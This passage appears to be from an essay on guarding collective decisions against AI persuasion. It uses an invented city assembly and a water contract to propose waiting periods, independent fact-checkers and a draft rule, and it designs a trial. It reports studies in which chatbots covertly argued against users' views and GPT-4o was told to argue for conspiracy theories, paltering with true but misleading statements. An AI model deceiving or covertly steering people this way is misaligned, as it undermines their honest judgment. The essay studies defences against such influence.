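3. Have independent people and systems check them. The checkers should have no tie to the operator or the company that built the adviser. For each claim they report whether it is true, what evidence they used and what the adviser left out.

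4. Hear the best opposing case. Its advocate gets the transcripts and the checkers' findings early enough to use them, and the same checkers examine her claims.

5. Vote afresh. After both sides have restated their case in one session, members vote on the contract as if for the first time. Any earlier vote lapses, so that nobody has to move publicly for a reversal.

In the invented city, the list and the results might look like this:

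| The adviser's claim | How the city checks it | Days needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bills will fall by 8% | An auditor rebuilds the forecast from the operator's accounts | 20 | True for five years, after which the price cap ends |
| A third of the old pipes will fail within ten years | Engineers dig up a sample | 15 | True |
| The city cannot borrow enough to replace them | The treasurer asks two banks for terms | 7 | False |
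| No customer has ever sued the operator | A lawyer searches court records and reads its contracts | 4 | True, but the contracts forbid customers to sue |

Two of the four claims are true but misleading, so the checkers must report omissions. In a third conspiracy experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theory, the share of false claims fell to 5.9% and its effect on belief shrank by about two thirds, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. The researchers call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A checker who only marks each sentence true or false will miss it. The opposing advocate is a second safeguard because she has a motive to look for the missing context.

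The engineers' dig gives members better reason to believe a true claim, which an empty wait could only have weakened.

The city could also base the length of the wait on how long the checks in the table take. The slowest takes twenty days, and members need perhaps ten more to read the findings, question the auditor and hear the other side, which makes thirty days whatever the shape of the decay curve. If the slowest check took three days, the city could vote after two weeks and lose little. If the auditor needed fifty days, a vote on day thirty would come too early. The city can ask its auditor how long the checks will take, whereas the shape of the decay curve remains unknown.

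### If the checkers use the same AI

One objection is that the checkers will use AI too. An auditor with twenty days to review hundreds of pages of accounts may well ask a chatbot to summarize them, possibly the same model the assembly consulted. If that model repeated an earlier mistake, its answer would look like independent confirmation. A ban on AI would be hard to enforce and would slow the checks.

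The corrective conversations show that a check can work even when it uses the same model as the adviser. In the second conspiracy experiment, standard GPT-4o produced the false claims and a fresh copy of it rebutted them. In the experiment with newer systems, GPT-4o also corrected the arguments of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, so a checker need not be as advanced as the adviser. Corrections worked in these cases because the falsehoods came from the instructions. GPT-4o had plenty of accurate information about moon landings and vapor trails, and used it when the researchers asked it to.

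A copy is much less useful when the adviser was honestly mistaken. If the model underestimates repair costs because its training data are out of date, a fresh copy will probably underestimate them too. Suppose the adviser made ten false claims and a checker misses 20% of such errors. Two checkers whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss 4% of them, or 0.4 claims on average. Two copies of one model that overlook exactly the same errors would miss two claims on average, the same as one copy alone, yet their agreement would make people more confident.

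The city therefore needs checks that make errors for different reasons. It can require a model from another company, and require every finding to be based on evidence from outside any model, such as a signed loan offer, a court record or a length of pipe. AI may help the auditor find the right page of the accounts, as long as a person then reads it.

The clerk can also test the checkers by adding ten false figures of her own to the list and counting how many they catch. She must remove these figures before the findings reach the members. If the checkers catch only six, a report that finds no errors in the adviser's claims deserves limited trust. Ten figures give only a rough estimate, since checkers who catch six could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But if they catch only two, that is reason enough to postpone the vote and find other checkers.

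## How a waiting period can fail

The success of the thirty-day procedure for the water contract depends on what people do during the wait. Members may keep consulting the AI adviser, spread its arguments or defend the positions they took on the first day. They may also treat the final vote as a formality, or declare an emergency and skip the wait. Opponents may prolong the delay until a good contract is lost. Some researchers doubt that such a rule is needed, because they see little evidence that AI changes minds outside experiments.

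### Going back to the adviser

The waits calculated earlier assume that each member talks to the adviser only once. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, describes how a persuader whose effect is temporary could still keep people convinced, as long as they trust it above other sources and come back before the effect wears off.

Suppose the members talk to the adviser once a month, each conversation adds 12.9 points, and 39% of the accumulated influence survives each month. Right after the nth conversation, the total is

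12.9 × (1 + 0.39 + 0.39² + ... + 0.39^(n−1))

However many conversations there are, this sum stays below 12.9 / (1 − 0.39), or about 21 points.

| Monthly conversations so far | Influence right after the latest one | Influence thirty days later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 17.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 3 | 19.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 4 | 20.7 points | 8.1 points |
| Upper bound | 21.1 points | 8.2 points |

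A single return visit to the adviser can be enough to defeat the waiting period. An assembly that would have averaged 46 without the adviser averages 63.9 if members consult it on day zero and again on the morning of the vote. The same assembly would have averaged 58.9 if it had voted on day zero.

Assuming that effects add up probably overstates the adviser's influence. A second conversation repeats some of the first, and people who already agree have less room to move. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began relatively opposed to a proposal and 3.7 points among those who began relatively favorable. For weekly conversations, the same formula gives a limit of 65 points, which would push the assembly's average above 100. But the 21-point bound also assumes that old influence keeps fading at the same rate.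 If 14% of each conversation's effect never fades, each conversation leaves a lasting 1.8 points, and ten monthly conversations would add up to about 34 points.

The best test of continued contact so far found almost no effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports a preregistered field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

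Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert effect equals 1 percentage point and the open one 21. These percentage points are shares of people, unlike the 21-point bound, which is a distance on a 0 to 100 scale. If the assembly members' ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the covert effect would be 0.7 points and the open one 7.2.

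So using a slanted chatbot for two months doesn't by itself build up a large influence. The city need not worry much about a member who uses the adviser to draft letters, even if it adds a remark about water pipes. The experiment is less informative about a member who returns to ask about the contract. The covert effect depended on how often participants raised the policy as well as how far the chatbot moved them each time, and a member who consults the adviser about the contract raises the subject every time. Participants in the open condition had only one conversation about the policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second or third would have added anything, and the 21-point bound remains untested for deliberate, repeated consultation.

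Some evidence suggests that people may return to the AI during a waiting period. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people whom the AI had argued into a theory later reported more trust in AI than people whom it had argued out of one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and reports that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Emotional support is very different from advice on a contract, but the result suggests that talking to an AI can change whom people turn to.

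The adviser may also tailor its answers to the returning member. Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users asked the same political questions with memory on and off, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). With memory on, answers leaned slightly toward the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. This lean followed established party loyalties. If answers lean similarly toward newly formed opinions, a member whom the adviser persuaded on day zero would get slightly more agreeable answers on day ten.

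The city can detect return visits from the adviser's logs, but members may also ask other chatbots on their own phones, so a ban would be hard to enforce. Closing the city's adviser ten days before the vote would help only somewhat, since 52% to 73% of the last conversation's effect would remain, according to the curves fitted earlier. The city would do better to let members return with the adviser's memory turned off, and to save the new transcripts and send any new claims to the checkers.

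Warnings may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning shown before the conversation and, in one study, added information about the particular model's motives. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in which disclosing that a chatbot was meant to persuade reduced its effect. But in *Just the facts*, an open warning reduced the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs by only an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. The warning may have done nothing, though a useful reduction is still possible. Conspiracy beliefs may also respond differently from policy opinions. A warning costs almost nothing, and the city should show it at the start of every conversation, since a later warning can wear off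 before the vote.

### Defending a stated view

A member who tells a local newspaper on day two that the contract will save the city has a reason to keep believing it. Changing her mind would mean admitting a mistake in public, so she may read the auditor's report mainly for ways to defend herself. The adviser's influence on her could then fade completely without changing her vote.

The evidence for this is indirect. In the online bargaining experiment described earlier, 86% of the people who received an unfair offer kept their first answer after a day to reconsider. They may have felt committed to it, but inertia could also explain the result, just as it could explain why some consumers in Harrison's experiment never canceled. None of these people was an elected official, and the pressure to keep a first answer is probably stronger for officials because they have reputations to protect.

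If commitment has an effect, members who had spoken publicly should change their views less than members who had kept quiet. Suppose both groups began equally favorable to the contract and read the same critical findings, and the quiet members then moved 10 points against it while the outspoken members moved 2. Commitment would be a natural explanation, but people who speak out early may also be surer of their opinion to begin with.

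The rule itself can commit members to their early views. A show of hands on day zero makes every member take a side when the adviser's influence is greatest. The poll in which members give the clerk their reasons carries a smaller risk of this, so the clerk should keep the answers confidential. Members can change their answer without contradicting themselves if the final question is "Should the city sign, given these findings?" rather than "Do you still support the contract?", which asks whether they were right before.

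Commitment can also weaken the adviser's influence. If members each privately write down their opinion and the reasons for it before the first conversation, the urge to be consistent draws them back to that opinion. This also makes them less open to good advice, which is one more reason to keep the notes private.

### Persuaded members persuade others

Participants in experiments on retention mostly return to families and colleagues who did not take part. The assembly members spend the thirty days with 50 others who heard the same case. A member who has forgotten the adviser's figure for repair costs may hear it again from another member, so the adviser's influence could fade more slowly than in the experiments.

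The adviser can also indirectly influence people who never used it. If only 17 of the 51 members had consulted it, the assembly's average would rise by 17 × 12.9 / 51 = 4.3 points. Suppose each of the 17 then tries to persuade a different two of the other 34 members. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ordinary survey-takers who tried to persuade others moved them by 4.7 points. At that rate, these conversations would add 34 × 4.7 / 51 = 3.1 points to the average.

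The secondhand effect can matter more by the time of the vote because it is newer. If those conversations take place on the last day, the direct effect has faded from 4.3 to 1.7 points while the secondhand effect is still 3.1. The total is 4.8 points, slightly more than the adviser's effect on day zero. This is a pessimistic scenario for the city because it assumes that every persuaded member campaigns and no opponent does. The survey-takers could also earn money by being persuasive.

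Some evidence suggests that people do not pass on everything an AI persuades them of. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. Conversations in which the AI argued against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on the posts, but those in which it argued for one had little effect, even though they changed beliefs. People may hesitate to share a theory that could embarrass them, or may be less sure of it than their ratings suggest. A councillor has no such reason to hide an opinion about water bills, so the result is only mildly reassuring for the city.

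The clerk can use the saved transcripts to trace how the adviser's case spreads. It has spread if a distinctive figure that first appeared in the adviser's messages later appears in a newspaper, or in a speech by a member who never consulted the adviser. The city should worry most if the figure appears in the auditor's working papers, because then the checkers are no longer independent. Asking speakers to name the source of each figure would slow the spread, and so would publishing the checkers' findings before the main debate.

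### A second vote that changes nothing

After a few uneventful years, a city may treat the second vote as a formality. Nobody opens the findings, and the assembly confirms its earlier choice in five minutes. The contract then looks safer than it would have after a single vote, because people can say the assembly considered it twice.

A second approval should reassure people only if bad contracts are more likely than good ones to fail the second vote. In the invented comparison of 100 cities, 20 of the 100 contracts are bad. If the adviser's influence does not fade, all 100 pass the second vote, and 20% of them are bad. If the members' earlier opinions were no better than chance, the wait stops 30 contracts, but 14 of the 70 that pass are bad, which is still 20%. If their earlier opinions were fairly good, 82 contracts pass and 10 of them are bad, or about 12%.

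A city therefore can't judge its rule by how often the second vote overturns the first. If that never happens, the rule may be useless or the first decisions may have been sound, and even a rule under which almost a third of decisions are overturned may be stopping them at random. The city can learn more from what happened between the votes, such as whether members opened the findings, whether anyone asked the auditor a question, and whether a serious error in the adviser's case lost it votes.

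If voters and regulators are as unimpressed by delay as the rule-makers in Grossmann's experiment, the false assurance a waiting period gives will do little harm outside the assembly, but members may still reassure themselves. One remedy is to have each member write, before the final vote, two sentences on the finding that counts most against their own position. This is hard to do without reading the findings, although a member could ask a chatbot to write the sentences.

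### Declaring an emergency

Some decisions can't wait thirty days. If a burst main left half the city without water, members would ignore a rule that forbade the assembly to act. Any workable rule therefore needs an exception for urgent decisions, and the adviser can argue that the exception applies. It might tell members that the pipes could fail within weeks, or that the operator will withdraw its offer on Friday.

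If the members themselves decide what counts as an emergency, they do so when the adviser's influence is strongest. A supermajority requirement gives less protection than it seems to. With the bell curve used earlier, the adviser raises the share of members who favor the contract from 42% to 67%, or 34 of 51 votes, which is exactly a two-thirds majority. If everyone who favored the contract also voted to skip the wait, they would have just enough votes to pass the exception.

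New York has long had a rule of this kind. Its constitution requires lawmakers to have a bill in its final form for three days before they pass it, unless the governor certifies facts that, in the governor's opinion, call for an immediate vote. In January 2013, Governor Andrew Cuomo used the exception for a gun-control bill he had championed, and both chambers passed it within about a day. The haste may have been justified, but the exception let a supporter of the bill decide whether it was urgent enough to skip the waiting period.

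A city can track how often it uses its exception to the waiting period and where each claim of urgency began. If the word "emergency" appears in the transcripts before any engineer has used it, the clerk should be suspicious. The decision to skip the wait should belong to someone who has not talked to the adviser and has no stake in the contract, such as a judge or an engineer from another city.

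The city can also limit the emergency exception to measures that it can end within, say, ninety days. The assembly can then have a burst main repaired at once and still wait before signing a thirty-year contract. If the operator sets the deadline, the operator can also move it, so the city can refuse to consider any offer that expires before the wait ends. The EU's mortgage rules solve the same problem by keeping the lender's offer binding during the reflection period.

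### Opponents who play for time

Delay also gives power to people who want the decision to fail. An opponent of a sound contract may ask for a second audit on day 28 and a third on day 55. Meanwhile, a city that needs new pipes loses $50,000 a day by the earlier figures, or $1.5 million a month. If the operator gives up and leaves, the opponent has stopped the contract without persuading anybody.

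Honest and obstructive requests for another check can look alike, because a serious problem may really come to light as late as day 28. It helps to ask what the proposed check could change. A request to test whether the price cap ends after five years specifies a claim, a method and a result that would weaken the case for signing. A request for "further study", which specifies none of these, is a warning sign, and so are repeated requests about points the checkers have already settled.

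The simplest protection is a fixed end date, after which the assembly must vote. Similarly, under Britain's Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, the House of Lords can delay most bills for only about a year before the House of Commons can pass them alone. The water assembly could allow one extension, for one named check, lasting no longer than that check takes. This limit would sometimes force a vote before every question is answered, but without it a determined minority could use any waiting period to block a decision indefinitely.

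### Is AI persuasion too weak to need a rule?

A more basic objection is that these rules guard against a danger that barely exists. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats skilled humans at persuasion in experiments but finds no sign of this in public life. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads before the 2026 US midterm elections, and Republicans, who did about 90% of the spending, lost badly and fell short of their polls in key races. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations using its models covered five, none of which had gained traction with real audiences. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have volunteered their attention and may not hold their opinions strongly.

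Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also sees getting people's attention as the main obstacle. Persuading people who are listening is easier than getting them to listen, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which makes AI cheaper but not drastically so. Kalla likewise concludes from his field experiment that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations.

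The election evidence is weaker than the field experiment. Most of the $187 million paid for pictures and videos, which are poor evidence about conversations, and many other things decided the elections. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* quotes experts who warn that some foreign interference may not have come to light yet. But good figures support the argument about attention. In CBS News's *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a Democratic consulting firm said that its more than 3 million texts had led to over 35,000 conversations. If each text went to a different voter and each conversation moved opinion by 12.9 points, the average effect across all those voters would be about 0.15 points. An AI can therefore be very persuasive in conversation and still have almost no effect on an election.

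The same arithmetic gives a different result for the assembly, where all 51 members have the conversation. They asked for the advice and have a decision to make, so nobody has to win their attention, and their situation is more like Kalla's open conversation than his covert one. An effect of 21 percentage points would be about 11 of the 51 votes, and an effect of one point would be about half a vote.

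People also act on AI advice about their own affairs. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to talk with an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of the economy largely unchanged. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports effects on political behavior. In a Rutgers University study of about 3.9 million conversations, described in Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, users objected to an answer in only 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for evidence in 0.22%. Many of those answers may have contained nothing to object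 to.

The comparison with the open condition is limited because the chatbot there was set up to persuade, and an ordinary adviser usually is not. In the election audit by CITP Blog, ChatGPT openly recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. An adviser that lays out both sides may move members much less than 12.9 points, or move them in different directions. The case for a waiting period is therefore strongest where someone with a stake in the outcome chose the adviser, wrote its instructions or supplied its data, as the operator did if the auditor was right about the water adviser.

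## Writing and testing a delay rule for a collective decision

Delay rules already exist for many collective decisions. Sweden's parliament must vote twice to change the constitution, Britain's upper house can delay bills, a US president can have a strike postponed, and many countries stop election campaigns shortly before the vote. The water assembly can borrow from these rules, but only some of them would help against an influence that lasts.

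### Sweden: two votes with an election between them

To change a fundamental law, Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must pass the same text twice, with a general election in between. According to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, this is meant to allow time to reflect and think through the consequences. *The Instrument of Government* (2024), the fundamental law that sets out this procedure, requires at least nine months between the day the proposal reaches the chamber and the election.

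Some influence may fade in nine months, but the main protection is that different people decide. Newly elected members can reject a proposal even if the influence on their predecessors hasn't faded at all (100% retention), as long as the new members don't share the same error. Voters also get new information, because the Riksdag decided in 1976 that they must hear about pending amendments before each election.

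On November 4, 2026, the new Riksdag confirmed an amendment that the previous one had passed in October 2025. Under it, from April 2027, constitutional amendments will need the support of two thirds of all members, or 233, in the second vote. Five parties alone supplied 243 votes for the change, enough to meet the new threshold, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). Sweden kept its waiting period and added a stricter limit, much as the rule-makers in Grossmann's experiment combined waits and limits.

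One confirmed amendment is weak evidence of what the wait achieves. Ruotsi (2025) writes in *Political Consensus in the Balance* that Swedish constitutional changes have traditionally had broad support, although a simple majority was enough. Parties know that their proposal has to survive an election, so the rule may have much of its effect before the first vote, by discouraging proposals with narrow support.

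Because both votes must be on identical wording, nobody can add an unexamined clause or remove a bad one before the second vote. A week after the November 4 vote, the Riksdag confirmed a package that protected the right to abortion and also let the state revoke some people's citizenship. Edlund reports in *Rödgrön splittring om återkallande av medborgarskap* that the Left Party and the Greens largely supported the abortion part but voted against the package because of the rest.

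### Britain: a delay and a reversal

The House of Lords can in practice delay a bill for at least 13 months before the elected House of Commons can override it, according to the Hansard Society's *Two houses go to war* (2024). The delay is supposed to allow scrutiny and new arguments before the Commons decides again. The Commons has overridden the Lords in this way only seven times since 1911 and, the Hansard Society notes, never for a bill introduced by an individual member.

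A recent bill of that kind would have let terminally ill adults in England and Wales get help to end their lives. The Commons first backed it by a majority of 55, then by 23 in June 2025. In the Lords, members proposed more than 1,200 amendments, seven people tabled or sponsored over 800 of them, and the bill ran out of time in April 2026, according to LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying*. In September 2026 the Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 to 270, according to Boston 25 News' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026).

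The delay may not have changed minds, because the majority had already more than halved before the Lords received the bill. Turnout also fell. The June 2025 vote was 314 to 291. By September 2026, votes for the bill had fallen by 44 and votes against by 5, which eliminated the majority.

Some members did change sides. Janet Daby said she had dreamed of dying and death because she had not been "entirely comfortable" with her earlier support. Her account sounds more like an old doubt returning than a response to new evidence. No general election took place between these votes, so a new set of members can't explain the result, though it could in Sweden.

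### Strikes and silent election eves

Under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, a US president can ask a federal court to halt a strike or lockout that would endanger national health or safety. The two sides then bargain with the help of federal mediators. After 60 days, a board of inquiry reports the employer's last offer. The workers have 15 days to vote on it by secret ballot, and officials have 5 more to certify the result, for a total of 80 days. The delay can change the outcome by giving the two sides time to make new offers and by letting the workers themselves decide on the employer's last one.

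In October 2002, President George W. Bush used the procedure to reopen the West Coast ports after employers had locked out the dockworkers. The two sides reached a deal in November, before the 80 days ended. They might have settled anyway, but the procedure at least kept the ports open in the meantime. The water assembly gets no such benefit from a delay, because its pipes keep leaking while it waits.

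Pre-election silence periods usually ban campaigning for a day or two. Because they keep out new arguments, they can work only by letting emotions calm and influence fade. One day is very short for this. If campaign ads lose half their effect in four days, about 84% of it remains after one day. For AI conversations about policy, the curves fitted earlier imply that 83% to 97% remains. The bans also apply only to campaigners, so a voter can still ask a chatbot for advice the night before.

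A silence period can also protect a false claim from correction. In May 2017, someone posted stolen emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign online just before France's silence period began, and his team had almost no time to respond. Macron won easily, but claims that nobody was allowed to answer could have decided a closer race. An assembly that bans late persuasion should therefore exempt corrections.

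### Why one adviser is different

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why a majority can be right much more often than its individual members. Suppose each of the 51 assembly members would judge a contract correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right about 93% of the time, because members who judge correctly usually outvote those who don't.

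Now suppose all of them consult one AI adviser that is right about 80% of contracts, and each member votes as it recommends three times out of four. The chance that a given member is right becomes

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%

Every member judges better than before. But the majority follows the adviser almost every time, so the assembly is right only about 80% of the time.

| Advice | A given member is right | The majority is right |
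|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 93% |
| The same adviser for everyone | 65% | 80% |
| A different adviser for each member, with unrelated errors | 65% | 99% |
| The same adviser for everyone, after a thirty-day empty wait | 62% | 85% |

The last row assumes that the adviser moved each member's chance of voting correctly up or down, and that 39% of this shift remains after thirty days. During the wait, individual members become slightly less accurate because they lose some good advice, but the assembly becomes more accurate because its members' mistakes become less alike. The fading of an adviser's influence can therefore help a group even when it would harm a person deciding alone.

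The 93% is optimistic because colleagues read the same newspapers and belong to the same parties, so their errors are not fully independent. The result also depends on how good the adviser is. If the adviser were right about 95% of contracts, a thirty-day empty wait would make almost no difference. A wait long enough to remove all of the adviser's influence would leave the assembly to its own judgment and lower the majority's accuracy from 95% to 93%.

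Elections have the same problem on a larger scale. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warn that even weak biases in widely used AI systems could significantly change the distribution of political beliefs in a population.

### A draft rule for the assembly

The numbers in this draft are starting points that a city would have to adjust.

> **1. Decisions covered.** This rule applies to any decision that commits the city to more than 2% of its yearly budget and that the city could not reverse within two years. Linked contracts count as one decision.

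The clerk can apply both tests without judging whether a conversation was manipulative. The clause applies whether or not members used AI, because they could consult a chatbot on their phones and deny it. It would also cover refusing an offer that could never be renewed, since an adviser can talk an assembly out of a good contract.

The thresholds exempt small matters from the rule. Sweden's two-thirds requirement, by contrast, will cover even minor technical changes to the fundamental laws. According to Ruotsi, critics wanted stricter rules only for the more important provisions, but the government replied that it is extremely difficult to say which ones those are. Money and duration are easier to measure than importance. The sentence on linked contracts stops an operator from avoiding the rule by offering five six-year contracts instead of one thirty-year contract.

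> **2. Length.** On the first day, the clerk schedules the vote for ten days after the slowest required check is expected to finish. Days spent on other notice periods count toward the wait.

The required waits calculated from fading ranged from five days to indefinite, whereas an auditor can say roughly how long an audit takes. For the water contract, the audit time gives a wait of thirty days. Without the rule's second sentence, delays could accumulate, because Grossmann found that rule-makers tend to add a wait without relaxing existing restrictions.

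> **3. Checks.** The mayor may sign only after the clerk certifies that independent checkers have published findings on the main claims and that an opponent has answered the adviser's case. If the clerk omits a check, she must publish the reason before the vote.

Sweden has a similar requirement. The government or a parliamentary committee must ask the Council on Legislation, a body of current and former senior judges, for an opinion on many kinds of bill. They may skip this step if the opinion would add nothing or if waiting would cause serious harm. When the government sends the Riksdag such a bill without an opinion, it must explain why.

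The city should copy the duty to give reasons, but not the rule in *The Instrument of Government* that the lack of an opinion never stops a law from applying. That rule may be acceptable for a law, because parliament can repeal it. The city can't get out of the water contract after signing it, so a missing check has to prevent the city from signing.

> **4. Contact with advisers.** No AI system may advise more than a third of the members. Members may go back to their adviser until ten days before the vote, with its memory off and the conversation saved. Checkers may publish corrections until the vote.

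With three advisers whose errors are unrelated, the majority in the earlier example would be right about 87% of the time. That is slightly better than with one adviser and a thirty-day empty wait, and the assembly could vote on the first day. In practice the gain would be smaller, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. Members could also get around the limit by asking a colleague's chatbot.

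Ten days without the adviser removes only part of its influence but gives the checkers time to deal with its latest claims. The clause's last sentence avoids the problem with election silence.

The city could also have software warn members during a conversation with an AI. *AI Watchdog* tested four kinds of warning about manipulative tactics against a control group. Some participants learned about the tactics beforehand, while others got a warning when the software detected one, and half of each of these groups also had to write something. Only the warnings given during the conversation without a writing task significantly changed how often people made the decision the AI was steering them toward. The other versions may have had effects too small to detect, but the result is a reason to keep warnings short and well timed.

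> **5. Exceptions.** A judge from another city who has not consulted the adviser may shorten the wait based on written evidence from an engineer. The exception covers only measures that end within ninety days.

Sweden instead relies on a very large majority. Its nine-month minimum can be shortened only if five sixths of the Committee on the Constitution agree, or 15 of its 17 members. In the assembly, five sixths would be 43 of 51 members. The adviser in the earlier examples won over 34 members, or 41 when opinions began closer together, which is only two votes short of the threshold. A slightly more persuasive adviser could have reached it, whereas an outside judge isn't exposed to the adviser.

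> **6. The end of the wait.** The wait ends on the date set. The assembly may postpone the vote once, to finish one named check. It then takes a new vote on the text the checkers examined, with a separate vote on any part that could stand alone. If a third of the members ask, a panel of residents who have not used the adviser must also approve the text on the same day.

The first two sentences prevent what happened to the assisted dying bill in the Lords, where a few members could hold up the bill until its time ran out. Separate votes avoid the choice the Left Party and the Greens faced in Sweden. For the water contract, members might vote separately on an optional extension from thirty years to forty.

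Like an election, the residents' panel changes who decides. The clerk would draw its members by lot and give them the checkers' findings, so the panel would protect the city even if the adviser's influence on the assembly hadn't faded. Sweden similarly requires the support of a third of the Riksdag's members for a referendum on a pending amendment. Without the vote on the same day, 17 determined opponents could use the panel to delay every contract.

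### Has anyone tested such a rule?

As of late 2026, no published trial appears to combine AI persuasion with a mandatory wait before the decision. The retention experiments included a delay, but most gave participants no binding decision to make. The research on waiting periods didn't involve AI.

The closest experiment is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), in which people chose a book with the help of a shopping system that could promote sponsored titles. They could keep the book or exchange it for a $1 bonus. They could make that choice again after the researchers revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored. In the versions where the AI tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points.

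This resembles a cancellation right with a disclosure attached. It suggests that disclosure alone changes few decisions, but no wait was required, so it doesn't show how many more decisions a wait of a day or a month would have changed.

### A trial of the rule

The trial would randomly assign people to one of six conditions:

| | Vote immediately | Vote after an empty wait | Vote after a wait with independent checks |
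|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neutral information | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Each participant first reads about a proposal, such as a contract for a town's water supply, and rates it from 0 to 100. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) similarly asked people for their judgment and their confidence in it before showing them any advice. Half the participants then talk to an AI that argues for approval. The other half have a conversation of the same length that gives background facts but no recommendation.

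Everyone completes one session on day zero and another on day thirty. People in the immediate conditions vote in the first session but still return for the second. Otherwise, only those who had to wait could drop out before voting, and the groups would no longer be comparable. Grossmann similarly made every version of his game last two days.

The vote should have real consequences. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* linked each of its eight issues to a real British petition. In this trial, each decision could trigger a real payment that participants cannot reverse, such as one to a local project.

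### How many people it needs

The main result is a difference between differences. Suppose AI advice raises support by 12 points when people vote immediately and by 9 points when they vote after an empty wait. The wait has then reduced the AI's effect by 3 points, which statisticians call an interaction. In terms of the average ratings in conditions 1, 2, 4 and 5, it is

D = (M1 − M4) − (M2 − M5)

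With n people per condition and a standard deviation of σ, each average has a variance of σ²/n. D combines four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n. To detect a true interaction of size D with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each condition needs

n = 4σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / D²

With a standard deviation of 25 points and an interaction of 3 points, this gives 4 × 625 × 7.85 / 9, or about 2,180 people per condition. Comparing a checked wait with immediate voting or with an empty wait requires the same number per condition. All six conditions need about 13,080 people. If one in five doesn't return, the researchers must recruit about 16,350.

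A much smaller trial could detect the fading expected from the British figures. If the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 5, the interaction would be 7.9 points, and about 320 people per condition would be enough. The larger sample is needed to detect smaller effects, such as the extra benefit of checks over an empty wait. With that sample, a city could also conclude from a result near zero that a reduction of more than a few points was unlikely.

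Adjusting for the ratings taken at the start roughly halves the required sample, to about 1,110 per condition, if they correlate at 0.7 with the later ratings. Yes-or-no votes are less sensitive than ratings. Their standard deviation can be as high as 50 percentage points, in which case the smallest interaction that 2,180 people per condition could detect is about 6 percentage points.

### Counting good decisions that the wait prevents

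A trial that used only bad proposals would make any delay that weakens the AI's influence look good. Half of the proposals should therefore be good ones that the AI is right to argue for. The researchers could use old public decisions with known outcomes and change the names and places. They would need several dozen, because results from two or three might depend on peculiarities of those cases. The checkers must not know which proposals turned out well.

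Ideally, checks would reduce the AI's effect on bad proposals without changing its effect on good ones. Testing this requires comparing two interactions, which takes more people. Splitting the 13,080 participants evenly between good and bad proposals would put 1,090 in each of twelve groups, enough to detect a difference of about 6 points but not 3. Detecting a 3-point difference would require four times as many people in total.

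Suppose the participants who received AI advice voted as follows. The last column uses the gains, losses and daily cost of delay from the earlier comparison of 100 cities, 20 of which had bad contracts.

| Vote | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Net value for 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 67% | 75% | $64 million |
| After a thirty-day empty wait | 50% | 58% | −$6 million |
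| After a thirty-day wait with checks | 35% | 73% | $216 million |

In this invented result, the empty wait clearly weakens the AI's influence, but it prevents good and bad decisions equally and leaves the cities worse off than if they had voted at once. Researchers who measured only persuasion would still judge it a success. With checks, approval of bad proposals falls by 32 percentage points and approval of good ones by only 2.

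Even that result wouldn't prove that the city needs to wait. The researchers have the checkers' findings in advance, so they could show another group the findings on the first day and let them vote immediately. Testing this with and without AI advice would bring the trial to eight conditions and about 17,440 people.

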